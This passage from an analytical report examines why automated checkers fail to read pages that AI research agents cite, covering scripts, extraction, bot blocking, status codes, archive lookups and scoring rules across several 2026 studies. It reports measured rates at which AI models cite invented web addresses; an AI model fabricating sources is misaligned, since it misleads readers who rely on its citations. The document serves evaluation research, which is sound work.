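Chen and colleagues tested this between September and November 2026. They put secret codes in their test pages and asked each company's model to report them. A headless browser displayed the codes on every version of the page that was meant to show them. The fetching tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI returned the codes in ordinary HTML, but never those that a script had to add. When a page referred to a separate script file, none of the tools requested it.

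The tools also missed text inside script blocks in the original HTML, probably because they remove these blocks before passing the page to the model. About 40% of the popular homepages that the researchers checked have a script block containing JSON-LD, a format that describes the page to search engines and other programs.

On the bus ridership page, all three tools would therefore have returned "Loading..." and no figures. A checker with a full browser could get more of the page than the agent did, even without a paywall or bot blocking.

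These results are for the tools the companies offer to developers, and a company's own research agent may use something else. The script test did not include Google. According to Google's documentation, cited by Chen and colleagues, its tool reads a page from Google's index if the page is there and fetches it live otherwise. Google's search crawler runs scripts, so Gemini may read figures that a live fetch without scripts would miss. Agents from smaller developers also vary. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose fetching tool first used plain HTTP requests. These failed on pages built by scripts, so the developers switched to a browser engine.

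### Text extraction

The text extractor, which removes menus, advertisements and other clutter before the model reads the page, can also make the two copies differ. Many extractors classify each part of a page by features such as sentence length and number of links. A table of short entries can look like a menu by these measures, so the extractor may delete it. Another extractor may keep the numbers but run the rows together, so a judge can't tell which year 46.1 belongs to.

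Chen and colleagues found several other differences between the companies' tools. xAI's tool downloaded long pages in full but used only the first half megabyte, so a fact near the end of a very long page never reached the model. Most pages are much shorter, and the median homepage in their sample was 158 KB. OpenAI's tool could not use Markdown, XML, CSV or Word files, while Anthropic's and xAI's could. It relied on the file type declared in the server's header. When the researchers sent the same text under different labels, OpenAI's tool accepted it as HTML and rejected it as CSV. If an agent that relies on this tool cites a CSV file of ridership figures, it probably got them from somewhere else, such as a search extract.

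Some evaluators exclude material that is hard to extract. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected a large dataset of citations from ten AI models and removed those whose text was only code or tables. This avoids some unfair verdicts, but the claims readers most want checked may include ones that depend on a table of figures.

### Pages written for machines

Some sites now offer AI agents a separate version of each page, usually in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. Markdown leaves out most of the code in an HTML page, so it uses less of the limited text a model can read at once.

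Cloudflare publishes its documentation in both HTML and Markdown. The HTML version of the troubleshooting page for its AI Search product has a notice telling AI agents to stop and request the Markdown version instead, either by adding "index.md" to the address or by requesting Markdown in a header. An agent that uses the header will read the Markdown but may cite the ordinary address, where the checker gets the HTML. At least one automatically extracted copy of the HTML page contains only the notice. An LLM judge that received this copy would reject every claim that cited the page, even accurate ones.

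It is still rare for popular sites to return Markdown to programs that request it. Of the 776 homepages Chen and colleagues examined, 12 did. None of the AI fetchers they could identify requested Markdown, and OpenAI's would have rejected it. If a site has both HTML and Markdown versions of a page, they may not match. Automatic conversion from HTML will probably keep them close, but if people maintain the two separately, they can update a figure in one and not the other.

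### How much do two identical visits differ?

Two visits to the same page can return different copies even when their settings are identical. An evaluator needs to know how much such copies differ before attributing a difference between the agent's copy and the checker's copy to location, personalisation or scripts.

For *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing*, Zeber, Bird and colleagues (2020) ran 15 copies of the same browser on one server and had them all visit the same 1,000 popular sites at about the same time. For each site, they compared the sets of resources that two visits loaded from other domains, which are often advertisements, trackers, images and scripts. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

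$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is the number of domains two visits share divided by the number of different domains they load from in total. If each visit loads resources from ten domains and nine are the same, the overlap is 9/11, or about 82%. In the study, identical visits overlapped by 90% in the outside domains they contacted and by 81% in the addresses they loaded. Changing the date, the operating system or the network reduced the overlap further. Moving from a cloud server to a home connection generally made less difference than changing the operating system or visiting at a later date.

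*Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements* (Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues, 2021) compared networks and browsers on a larger scale. The researchers visited the homepages of 25,000 sites from a university, a home and a cloud data centre, using both an ordinary headless browser and one disguised to look more like a person's at each location. For 99.8% of the pages, all six visits started within a second of each other. The researchers repeated the experiment three times.

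Outright refusals that depended on the network or browser were rare. Only 72 sites always failed from the cloud but never from the other networks, compared with 11 for the home connection and 2 for the university. Another comparison found 69 sites that always failed for the ordinary headless browser but never for the disguised one. Differences in content were more widespread. Among known advertising and tracking domains, almost a fifth consistently received different amounts of traffic from the two browsers. The study is from 2020, before most publishers began to block AI crawlers, so refusals are probably more common now.

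Neither study measured the text of articles. An article's text can be identical in two visits that load different advertisements, so the 10% and 19% figures don't measure how often citation checks fail by chance. Jueckstock and colleagues also visited only homepages, whereas research reports mostly cite pages deeper in a site. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a comparison of web crawlers on 2,000 sites, cites earlier research that found inner pages differ from homepages in structure and in what they load from other companies.

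Chen and colleagues tracked the text of popular homepages by visiting them every ten minutes for a day. Of the 763 homepages with enough successful visits, 196 typically went less than half an hour between lasting changes. News articles and reference pages surely change much less often, so this proportion is more of an upper limit than an estimate for cited sources.

An evaluator can measure how much a benchmark's pages vary between identical requests by fetching each page twice, a few seconds apart, with the same settings and no cache. If a price or other figure differs between the two copies, a mismatch with the agent's figure is weak evidence that the agent made a mistake.

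## How often do checkers fail to read cited pages, and how do they score the failures?

Two studies from May 2026 measured how often a checking program could open the pages that AI systems cite, and their results differed widely. Seo and colleagues obtained text for 63.2% of citation pairs. In *Cited but Not Verified*, more than 94% of links opened for 12 of the 14 models. Five language models appear in both studies, so the choice of models can't explain most of the difference.

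### The CiteTrace crawl

To build their CiteTrace dataset, Seo and colleagues took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put all 11,200 questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The models had a search tool but were not research agents, and they gave about 11 citations per answer. This produced 1,271,046 citation pairs with 396,670 different web addresses.

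The researchers then ran a crawler that tried every address in four stages.

1. It followed any redirects, for up to 10 seconds, and removed tracking codes from the address.
2. It opened the page in a headless browser, with a limit of 15 seconds, and tried a plain HTTP client if the browser failed.
3. It extracted the page's text, with two other extraction methods in reserve, and kept at most 50,000 characters.
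4. It marked the page as a failure if the text had fewer than 50 characters or matched one of 16 patterns typical of block pages.

The crawler also obeyed robots.txt and waited two seconds between requests to the same domain.

CiteTrace's threshold for counting a page as read by the crawler is only fifty characters, so a two-paragraph newspaper teaser passes. The documentation for the released data lists a minimum of 3,000 characters, but one of the paper's examples uses a page with 2,061, so fifty seems to be the actual threshold.

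The crawler got text from 231,105 addresses, or 58.3%. The models cited these pages more often than the ones that failed (3.5 pairs per address against 2.8), so the crawl covered a larger share of pairs than of addresses. The failure rate was 41.7% for addresses and 36.8% for pairs, though Seo and colleagues, in their discussion of limitations, give 36.8% as the rate for addresses.

| Cause of failure | Addresses | Share of failed addresses | Citation pairs |
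|---|---|---|---|
| Script problems or bot blocking | 80,517 | 48.6% | 248,430 |
| PDF or Office file | 43,165 | 26.1% | 119,592 |
| Empty response | 29,290 | 17.7% | 68,787 |
| Server error or access denied | 6,662 | 4.0% | 16,837 |
| Timeout | 3,125 | 1.9% | 7,316 |
| Menu page, login page or other | 2,018 | 1.2% | 5,130 |
| Domain not found | 788 | 0.5% | 2,009 |

The largest category combines two problems, but bot blocking probably accounts for most of it because the crawler's browser ran scripts. Pages that returned a 404 and pages that the crawler skipped because of robots.txt don't have their own rows, so some rows must include failures not covered by their names.

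Unread PDFs are a different kind of failure, because a person could have opened most of them easily. Seo and colleagues' PDF citation counts for the ten models add up to 119,592, exactly the number of pairs in the second row, so the crawler seems to have read no PDFs. With a working PDF reader, it could have covered up to 72.6% of pairs.

### Failures by site, topic and model

Failure rates varied a lot by type of site.

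| Type of site | Addresses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forums and Q&A | 72,435 | 67.9% |
| Social networks and blogs | 28,146 | 55.0% |
| Academic | 52,657 | 37.0% |
| Government and non-profit | 28,704 | 33.3% |
| Commercial and other | 246,331 | 28.6% |
| News | 7,138 | 19.6% |

The addresses in this table add up to 435,411, almost 39,000 more than in the main results, but the number of failures is the same. The address identifiers in the released data go up to the larger number, so it is probably the count before the researchers merged addresses that led to the same page. If so, the failure rates in the table are a little too low. They imply an overall rate of 38.0%, compared with 41.7% in the main results.

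News sites have the lowest failure rate, 19.6%, which is surprising when so many of them try to keep AI crawlers out. One reason may be that their robots.txt rules mostly name the AI companies' crawlers. Another may be the 50-character threshold, since a paywalled article that returned only its opening lines would count as a success. The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the crawler got the whole article.

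Seo and colleagues attribute the failures on forums mainly to Cloudflare's bot blocking. These failures reduced the share of forums and Q&A sites in the sample from 16.6% of addresses before the crawl to 8.6% after it. The crawler also failed more often on pairs from business questions (47.8%) than on those from technology questions (25.7%).

The differences between models are even larger. The crawler got text for about 82% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's pairs and 42% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For xAI's two models, the shares were 53% and 58%. An evaluator who compares these models only on pages the crawler read is therefore using most of Claude's citations but fewer than half of Gemini's.

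Seo and colleagues also report a rate of "phantom" citations for each model, from 2.1% to 15.5%. They define these as citations whose address was never reachable, and they blame dead links and closed domains. The phantom citations of all ten models total 75,926, which is exactly the combined number of pairs in three rows of the table of causes: empty responses, menu or login pages, and domains not found. Only 2,009 of them come from domains the crawler couldn't find. About 90% are empty responses, and a site that returns nothing to a crawler may still work in a reader's browser.

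Google's two models had phantom rates above 14%, while no other model exceeded about 5%, possibly because Gemini returns links that redirect through Google's servers. If a redirect had expired, or took longer than the 10 seconds the crawler allowed, the crawler would have retrieved nothing even if the cited page still existed. The higher rates therefore may not mean that Gemini cites dead pages more often.

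### Why the other study found so few failures

In *Cited but Not Verified*, researchers at the accounting firm PwC ran the models as research agents with web search, on queries from *DeepResearch Bench* and from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. For each citation pair, a fetching tool that can handle JavaScript tried to open the page. The link scored 1 if the tool got accessible content, and 0 if it ran into a 404 or 403 error, a timeout or a block. The evaluation program retried up to five times, with five seconds between attempts.

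GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks. Two open-source models, Llama 4 Maverick (80.8%) and OSS-120B (83.9%), were the only ones with fewer than 94% of links passing. Pixtral Large, also open-source, scored 100%, but it produced a report with valid citations for only 16.7% of queries. The researchers describe a set of 130 queries, but no whole number of reports out of 130 gives 16.7%. The rates at which the models produced such reports all fit 30 queries per model, which would mean Pixtral's 100% is based on five reports.

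The comparison below covers the five models in both studies. The CiteTrace figures are calculated from Seo and colleagues' published counts.

| Model | Links that opened, *Cited but Not Verified* | Pairs with text, Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 42% |

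Both studies put the two Gemini models last, but the gap between the studies ranges from 17 to 52 percentage points.

PDFs explain some of it. They made up 9.4% of all pairs in CiteTrace and 13.3% of GPT-5 mini's pairs. *Cited but Not Verified* doesn't mention PDFs, but GPT-5 mini could hardly have reached 99.3% if the fetching tool had failed on every PDF. The tool must have either read these files or accepted them as working links without reading them.

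Retries could help with timeouts, server errors and perhaps empty responses, which together affected 7.3% of CiteTrace pairs. If the CiteTrace crawler had read every PDF and recovered all of these pairs, it would have covered about 80% of pairs. Nearly all of the rest failed because of scripts or bot blocking.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how the programs treated robots.txt and how many pages they requested. Seo and colleagues obeyed robots.txt, and *Cited but Not Verified* doesn't say whether its fetching tool did. The CiteTrace crawler visited almost 400,000 addresses, many of them on the same few forums, and a site is more likely to block a program that requests thousands of its pages than one that requests a few.

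The two studies also used different tests for whether a page had opened. *Cited but Not Verified* doesn't give a minimum text length or a list of block-page patterns, so a login form returned with the code 200 might have counted as a working link. However, an LLM judge also checked whether the first 5,000 characters of each page were on the same topic as the claim. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 81% to 96% of pairs passed this test. A login form would normally fail it, so block pages can't account for much of the gap. But teasers would pass in both studies because they are on topic.

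Different questions led the models to different sites, but this can't be the main explanation. The CiteTrace crawler failed on at least 19.6% of addresses for every type of site, so no mixture of these sites would bring the failure rate below 6%. Questions from Stack Exchange probably do produce more citations of forums, which are especially hard to crawl.

The agents' own tools may matter more. In CiteTrace, each model used its company's search tool, which can draw on a stored index of pages that refuse outside crawlers. The agents in *Cited but Not Verified* ran in the researchers' own system. If their tools fetched pages much as the checker did, the agents would rarely have cited pages that the checker couldn't open.

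So an evaluator can't assume that the share of readable pages in either study will hold for another benchmark. A group that tests its own agent with its own fetching tool might lose very few pages, but one that tests several companies' products from a university server could easily lose a third of them, with different pages missing for each product.

### When a system gets no score at all

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* reports the most extreme outcome, with no FACT scores for three of the thirteen systems in its main results. The three are Kimi K2, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research and OWL, an open agent framework. The OPPO team attributes the missing scores to four causes in an appendix.

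- **Anti-scraping measures.** Jina Reader often couldn't read pages from academic publishers, government agencies and companies. The examples include journal articles from Taylor & Francis and Wiley.
- **Invented addresses.** Some models gave links that don't correspond to real pages.
- **Text mistaken for an address.** The benchmark's extraction rules sometimes treated an ordinary academic reference as a link. In one case the program asked Jina Reader to fetch the authors, title and journal of an article about water infrastructure, and got an error.
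- **Timeouts and rate limits.** Slow connections or too many requests stopped the checker from getting the page in time.

Only invented addresses are clearly the agent's fault, and the examples for that category are doubtful. Two of the three are moe.gov.cn and gd.gov.cn, which are real domains belonging to China's Ministry of Education and the government of Guangdong province. A bare homepage is a poor citation for a specific claim, but these addresses weren't invented. Perhaps the sites refused a request from abroad, or didn't respond to an address without "www".

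The OPPO team doesn't give the number of failures in each category or for each system. The same problems must have affected the ten systems that got scores, so a published score doesn't show that the checker could read most of that system's sources.

The scores for Perplexity's agent suggest that missing results may have affected them as well. Its citation accuracy of 5.25% came with 29.31 effective citations per task. With the FACT formulas, dividing the second figure by the first gives

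$$\frac{\text{effective citations}}{\text{citation accuracy}} = \frac{\sum_t N_{s,t}}{\sum_t N_{s,t}/N_{u,t}}$$

This is the average number of citation pairs per report, weighted toward reports with higher accuracy. It comes to 558 for Perplexity, while the same calculation on Du and colleagues' original results gives about 35.

It seems unlikely that Perplexity's reports had gained sixteen times as many citations. The figures would make sense if the checker had produced results for only about six of the 100 tasks, and the program counted the other 94 as zeros in citation accuracy but left them out of the average for effective citations. If accuracy on the six was still 90%, the overall score would be 5.4%, and effective citations would stay close to the original 31. This is a guess that only the team's logs could confirm, but it would explain nearly all of the fall from 90.2% without Perplexity's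 citations having become any worse.

### How evaluators score an unreadable page

Suppose a report has 20 citation pairs, each with a different page. The judge finds that 12 pages support their claims and 3 don't, and the checker can't read the other 5. The score depends heavily on how the evaluator counts those five.

| What the evaluator does | Result |
|---|---|
| Counts them as unsupported | 12 of 20, or 60% |
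| Drops them | 12 of 15, or 80% |
| Marks them as unknown | 60% supported, 15% unsupported, 25% unknown |
| Finds other copies of 3 (2 support the claim) and drops the rest | 14 of 18, or 78% |
| Sends them to a person, who can read all 5 and finds that 4 support the claim | 16 of 20, or 80% |

Published evaluations differ on this, and some leave the rule unclear.

| Evaluation | Treatment of an unreadable page |
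|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Drop the pair |
| *Cited but Not Verified*, link score | Counts it as a failure |
| *Cited but Not Verified*, factual accuracy | Not stated |
| FACT, from Du and colleagues | The formulas would fit either counting it as unsupported or dropping it |
| *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | Leaves out the scores of three whole systems |

The FACT formulas are ambiguous about pairs whose page failed to load, because *N*<sub>u,t</sub> is the number of pairs that "undergo support judgment". If the judge receives an error message in place of the page, the pair is judged and almost certainly gets "not support". If the program sets the pair aside before the judge sees it, the pair is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions from the frontiers of science, also fetches pages with Jina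 Reader. Its judge returns 1 if the page supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so any failed page that reaches the judge will count against the agent.

A report can still score 0 when the evaluator drops unreadable pages, because FACT gives a 0 to any task without citation pairs. If a short report cites only three journal articles, and the journals' sites all block the checker, no pairs remain and the report scores 0. An evaluator can prevent this by applying the zero rule only to reports that had no citations to begin with.

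It is also unclear whether the factual accuracy score in *Cited but Not Verified* counts failed links as zeros. The judge gives 0 when the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain, so a blank page would probably score 0 if the program passed it to the judge. This would hardly change GPT-5.4's score, because almost all of its links opened, but 19.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's links failed. If those links count as zeros in its score of 34.3%, its accuracy on the pages that opened was about 42%.

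Dropping failed pages avoids blaming the agent for them, but the resulting score represents all of its citations only if the unread pages resemble the read ones. In CiteTrace they didn't, since the crawler lost two-thirds of forum addresses but only a fifth of news addresses. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the models' failure rates are lower bounds, because forums and blogs are often unsuitable sources and including the lost pages would have raised those rates.

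That argument has some force on whether the models chose suitable sources, but the lost PDFs count against it. Seo and colleagues note that these came mostly from research and official sources, whose absence makes the models look worse. The argument also has little bearing on whether the pages support the claims. A forum post may be a poor source of medical advice and still contain exactly the sentence the model attributed to it.

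Dropping failures also works only when the checker notices them. The CiteTrace judge could flag a pair as impossible to evaluate, and Seo and colleagues dropped the 6,878 flagged pairs. They describe the flag as a way to remove ambiguous cases and defective sentences from the answers, so it may not have caught every bad page. If a block page got past both the 16 patterns and this flag, the judge would not have found the claim there and would probably have called it fabricated. CiteTrace may therefore count some undetected failures as the most serious kind of error.

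An "unknown" label is more honest because it keeps unread pages visible in the results. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework that generates research tasks and evaluates the reports, labels statements as right, wrong or unknown. But it bases these labels on its own search for evidence, so "unknown" means that the search didn't settle whether the statement is true. It can label a statement right even if the cited page is blank. To evaluate citations, an evaluator needs a separate label for pages the checker couldn't read.

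None of these evaluations describes looking for another copy of a failed page, or asking a person to try it, as part of its scoring. Seo and colleagues suggest using saved copies from the Internet Archive as a future improvement. The CiteTrace crawl had too many failed addresses for people to check, since even at one minute each they would take about 2,760 hours. Checking by hand is much more manageable for a smaller benchmark. If 100 reports cite 30 pages each and a fifth of them fail, a person could try all 600 in about ten hours.

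## Can a checker tell a blocked page from a dead or invented one?

When a link in an agent's report fails to open, the agent may have invented the address, the page may have disappeared, or the site may have refused the checker. The agent is at fault if it invented the address, but it may not be if the page has disappeared, because the page could have supported the claim on the day the agent read it. A refusal is not evidence for or against the agent. Checkers can often recognise a refusal, but proving that a page never existed is much harder.

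Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tried to separate these cases in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They tested 23,269 addresses from reports that ten models and agents wrote for *DeepResearch Bench*, and 168,021 from three models' answers to ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions from 32 fields.

### Status codes and archive lookups

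The method doesn't involve reading the pages.

1. A program sends the server a HEAD request, which asks for a page's status code and headers but not its text. The user-agent header imitates an ordinary browser.
2. If the server replies with 403, 405 or 501, the program sends a GET request, which asks for the whole page. The codes 405 and 501 can mean that the server doesn't accept HEAD requests.
3. The program counts the address as "non-resolving" if it gets an error code, can't connect, or receives no reply in time. The exception is 403, which usually means that the site blocks bots.
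4. For each non-resolving address, the program asks the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, for a snapshot from any date. If there is one, the researchers call the address stale. If there isn't, they call it hallucinated.

On *DeepResearch Bench*, this method classed between 3.0% and 13.3% of each model's addresses as hallucinated.

The researchers also released *urlhealth*, an 83-line program that other checkers and agents can use. Its page on PyPI, the Python package index, defines four labels.

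| Label | What the program received |
|---|---|
| LIVE | Code 200 |
| DEAD | Code 404, and the Wayback Machine has a snapshot |
| LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | Code 404, and the Wayback Machine has no snapshot |
| UNKNOWN | Any other code, or no connection |

urlhealth is more cautious than the study's main method because it checks the archive only after a 404. If a newspaper's overloaded server returns 503, "service unavailable", for an article that has no snapshot, the main method would label the address hallucinated, while urlhealth would label it UNKNOWN. The published range of 3% to 13% comes from the main method, so it may include working pages whose servers were slow or overloaded when checked.

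### What the refused pages turned out to be

On ExpertQA, 6.6% of the addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a 403 error, with GPT-5.1 in between. Most of these errors came from academic sites, including about 1,157 from ScienceDirect, 713 from MDPI and 630 from ResearchGate. MDPI's journals are free to read, so a paywall can't explain its refusals. The share of addresses refused was 21–25% in architecture but only 3–9% in law, so a checker that treats refused pages as invented will penalise agents most in fields that rely on these publishers.

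Rao and colleagues then audited the addresses that urlhealth would label UNKNOWN, which were 5,898 of the 29,384 unique addresses in the ExpertQA data. For each model, they sampled 200 of these addresses in proportion to the replies the program had received and opened them in a headless browser.

| First reply | Addresses sampled | Showed real content | Showed a block page | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
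| 403 | 383 | 15.9% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| 429 (too many requests) | 110 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Connection error | 65 | 21.5% | 30.8% | 47.7% |
| Other | 42 | 19.0% | 4.8% | 76.2% |
| All | 600 | 32.0% | 57.0% | 11.0% |

Overall, 89.0% of the sample was live or blocked, compared with 99.7% of the 403 group. The researchers describe that group as 99.7% live, but the browser reached real content on only 61 of its 383 addresses. On another 321 it got a paywall, a challenge or some other block page. A block page shows that the site was working, but not that the cited article existed. A content delivery network can send a challenge before the request reaches the publisher's server, so a made-up article address may produce exactly the same screen as a real one.

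The "dead" column probably has errors too. The researchers found that every address that returned code 202 was dead, and they attribute this to servers that accept a request but never deliver anything. However, AWS's *CAPTCHA and Challenge action behavior* explains that Amazon's firewall sends 202 with a bot challenge. A headless browser that fails the challenge may see an almost empty page on a working site. The 202 replies are in the "other" row, which has 32 of the roughly 66 dead addresses. If all 32 were challenges, the dead share would fall from 11.0% to less than 6%, but the row includes other codes, so the correction is likely smaller.

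Amazon's firewall also sends a 405 with its CAPTCHA puzzles. The study's main method would count the URL as non-resolving, and as hallucinated if the page had no snapshot. Both kinds of reply carry the identifying header `x-amzn-waf-action`, so a checker that saves headers can recognise these blocks.

### Real pages that look invented

Some servers return a 404 to hide pages that exist, though a 404 still seems like much better evidence that a page was invented than a 403. The HTTP standard, as reproduced in parlov's documentation, lets a server answer 404 when it doesn't want to reveal that a forbidden page exists. Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* recommends a 404 for a restricted page that the user shouldn't know about, an address with no page, and an address where it's uncertain whether a page ever existed.

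GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, returns a 404 when a program requests a private repository without the right credentials. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that a 403 would confirm that the repository exists. Suppose an agent with access to a company's private repository cites a file there. An outside checker gets a 404, and the Wayback Machine has no copy because its crawler couldn't sign in either. The checker then labels the citation LIKELY_HALLUCINATED, even though the agent read the file.

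Private files are an extreme case, but the archive has the same difficulty with many other pages. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) lists logins, paywalls, bot blocking and heavy use of JavaScript among the reasons the archive can't save everything. A checker's fetch often fails for the same reasons, so the archive is least likely to have a snapshot of the pages where the checker needs one.

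The same analysis gives a rough idea of how often a missing snapshot would mislead a checker. The Pew Research Center had collected 5.4 million addresses of pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. The Internet Archive found that 26% of these pages were dead, including 16% with a snapshot in the Wayback Machine and 10% without one. A rule that treats a dead page without a snapshot as invented would have been wrong about 10 of every 26 dead pages, or 38%. For a subset of about a million general web pages, it would have been wrong about 14 of every 27, or 52%.

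These error rates may be lower for agents' citations, since agents probably cite prominent pages, which the archive is more likely to have saved. But the sample overstates the archive's coverage, because many of its addresses came from Common Crawl, whose recent data the Wayback Machine has imported. As a result, almost every dead page from the last three years had a snapshot. The analysis also counted any page that returned an error code as dead, so some of those pages may only have been blocked.

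About a quarter of the live pages, or 18% of the sample, also had no snapshot. If a site blocks a checker by returning a 404 for one of these pages, the checker will label the page as invented.

The lookup itself can also fail. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs* states that an empty answer means a page is "not archived or currently not accessible". According to a programmer's comment in Docs.rs' *lychee-lib 0.24.0*, the code of a link checker, the answer is empty "quite often" because the service is unreliable. A checker should repeat an empty lookup later before it reports that an agent invented a source.

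Small differences in an address can also cause a lookup to miss a saved page. Four OpenAI models in the study gave a total of about 109 addresses that didn't resolve, and the Wayback Machine returned no snapshot for any of them. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models fabricated every one. This is possible, but it would be odd for a search tool never to return an ordinary dead link. OpenAI's search tools often add a tracking code such as `utm_source=openai` to an address, and a lookup that includes the code can miss a snapshot saved without it. Seo and colleagues removed tracking codes before their crawl, but Rao and colleagues don't mention doing so.

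They also extracted the *DeepResearch Bench* addresses by searching the reports for text that starts with "http". This kind of search can easily include a closing bracket or a Chinese full stop that follows the address. The server would return a 404 for the damaged address and the archive would have no copy of it, even though the agent had cited a real page correctly.

### Invented pages that look real

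Mistakes in the other direction happen when a server sends the code 200 without the requested page. Some sites return their homepage for every unknown address, and others send a "page not found" message with a success code, which web archivists call a soft 404. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) also lists several sites that sent regional block pages with a 200. In each case urlhealth returns LIVE because it checks only the code.

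A checker can often detect this by requesting a second address on the same site that almost certainly doesn't exist, such as the cited address with twenty random letters at the end.

| Reply for the cited address | Reply for the random address | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 404 | The cited page probably exists, though the text may still be a login screen or teaser |
| 200 | 200, with the same text | The site sends this text for any address, so the code proves nothing |
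| 403 | 404 | The cited page probably exists but is restricted |
| 403 | 403 | The site refuses the checker, so the page may or may not exist |
| 404 | 404 | The page is missing, or the site hides it from this visitor |

This test takes one extra request per address and would have made the audit of 403 replies much more informative. It doesn't always work, because some sites restrict a whole section and return 403 for every address in it.

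A snapshot doesn't prove that a page existed, either. The archive may have saved a soft 404, so a checker needs to read the snapshot. It also needs to check the snapshot's date. Law (2025) points out in *New Study*, an analysis for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, that web crawlers try to fetch invented links in published AI-written text. If a page's only snapshot was taken after the agent wrote its report, the archive may have visited that address because of the report.

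### Are the published rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, meaning that the true rates should be at least as high. Whether this is correct depends on the balance between the two kinds of mistake:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} - \text{inventions missed} + \text{real pages labelled as invented}$$

The measured rate of invented addresses is a lower bound only if the count leaves out at least as many invented addresses as the number of real pages it wrongly includes. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that gaps in the archive inflate their count, but they argue that other factors outweigh this.

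One of these factors is leaving out the 403 replies, which lowers the rate if some of those addresses were invented. Nobody knows how many were, because the audit mostly got block pages for them. The other factor is the finding that 89% of UNKNOWN addresses were live or blocked, but this suggests that the main method counts too many failures. That method exempted only 403s. It counted connection errors as non-resolving, although more than half of the addresses with connection errors in the audit weren't dead. It would also count a 429 as non-resolving, although on ExpertQA the researchers treated Reddit, the source of most of the 429s, as live.

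The researchers give another reason in their description of the method, that gaps in the archive can make a hallucinated address look stale. This is backwards, since a missing snapshot can only make a real page look invented. An invented address looks stale when the archive has a snapshot it shouldn't have, such as one of a soft 404.

The 3% to 13% range is therefore better read as an estimate with errors in both directions. For some models, the true rate could be well below the published one.

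A comparison group would help measure the method's false alarms. An evaluator could put the same questions to an ordinary search engine and run the addresses it returns through the same method. Nearly all of these addresses were real when the search engine indexed them, so the share the method labels hallucinated would roughly equal its false alarm rate. Law made a simpler comparison and found that a 404 was returned by 0.84% of the addresses in Google's top 20 results, 0.86% of those Gemini cited and 2.38% of those ChatGPT cited. His figures cover only addresses already in Ahrefs's crawler database, which would lack most invented ones, so they can't be used to correct the Penn results.

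Agents can also use urlhealth themselves. When Rao and colleagues gave it to three models answering 435 ExpertQA questions, the share of non-resolving addresses fell from 4.9–16.0% to less than 1%. However, 10–20% of the addresses were still UNKNOWN, and an agent that follows the labels strictly would delete a correct citation to a private page.

### The case of moe.gov.cn

OPPO's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* includes moe.gov.cn and gd.gov.cn among its examples of non-existent or fabricated addresses. These are the real domains of a Chinese ministry and a provincial government, so the checker must have failed to read them for some reason other than invention.

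The checker's location is one likely reason a page fails to load. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible from abroad. About 10% explicitly blocked foreign visitors, while others may have had technical problems. More than 91% of the sites opened from Shanghai, according to a Korean news report on the study (김, *'인터넷 역만리장성' 쌓는 중국…자국 사이트 외국접근 막아*). Some sites block foreigners through the domain name system, which translates a site's name into a network address. A checker abroad may get the same "domain not found" error for these sites as for an invented domain.

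These figures show how little a failed fetch from abroad proves. Suppose that a share *q* of the Chinese government sites in a set of reports are invented, that invented sites always fail, and that real ones fail with probability *f*. Then

$$P(\text{invented} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)f}$$

If *q* is 5% and half of the real sites fail when checked from abroad, the probability that a failed site is invented is 9.5%. For a checker in Shanghai, where about 9% of real sites fail, the probability is 37%, so most of the failed sites would still be real.

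The missing "www", bot blocking or a timeout could also explain the failures. The appendix doesn't give the error for each address, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The Penn method would probably have avoided this mistake. The Wayback Machine almost certainly has snapshots of a national ministry's homepage, so after a failed connection the main method would have labeled the address stale, and urlhealth would have labeled it UNKNOWN. "Stale" would still be wrong for a working site, but it wouldn't mean that the agent had invented the address. A person could also have settled the question by opening both homepages from a connection in China.

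The OPPO team's third example, `https://go.isi/mda2`, can't lead to a public website from any country because no top-level domain called ".isi" exists. A checker can confirm this from the official list of top-level domains without sending a request to any site. But the agent may not have made the address up, because it could be a real link that lost its ending when the agent copied it.

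## When does the mismatch make citations look worse than they are?

A checker can reach a working page and still wrongly decide that it doesn't support the claim. This can happen when the checker gets no text and the evaluator counts that as lack of support, when the checker gets only part of the page, or when it gets a version with different facts. Partial pages are probably the hardest to notice, since an LLM judge can assess the text it receives correctly and still give the wrong verdict on the citation.

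### A figure in paragraph nine

Suppose a local newspaper keeps its article on bus ridership behind a paywall that the server enforces. In this invented example, the ninth paragraph reads:

> The transport authority counted 46.1 million journeys in 2024, up 12% from 41.2 million the year before.

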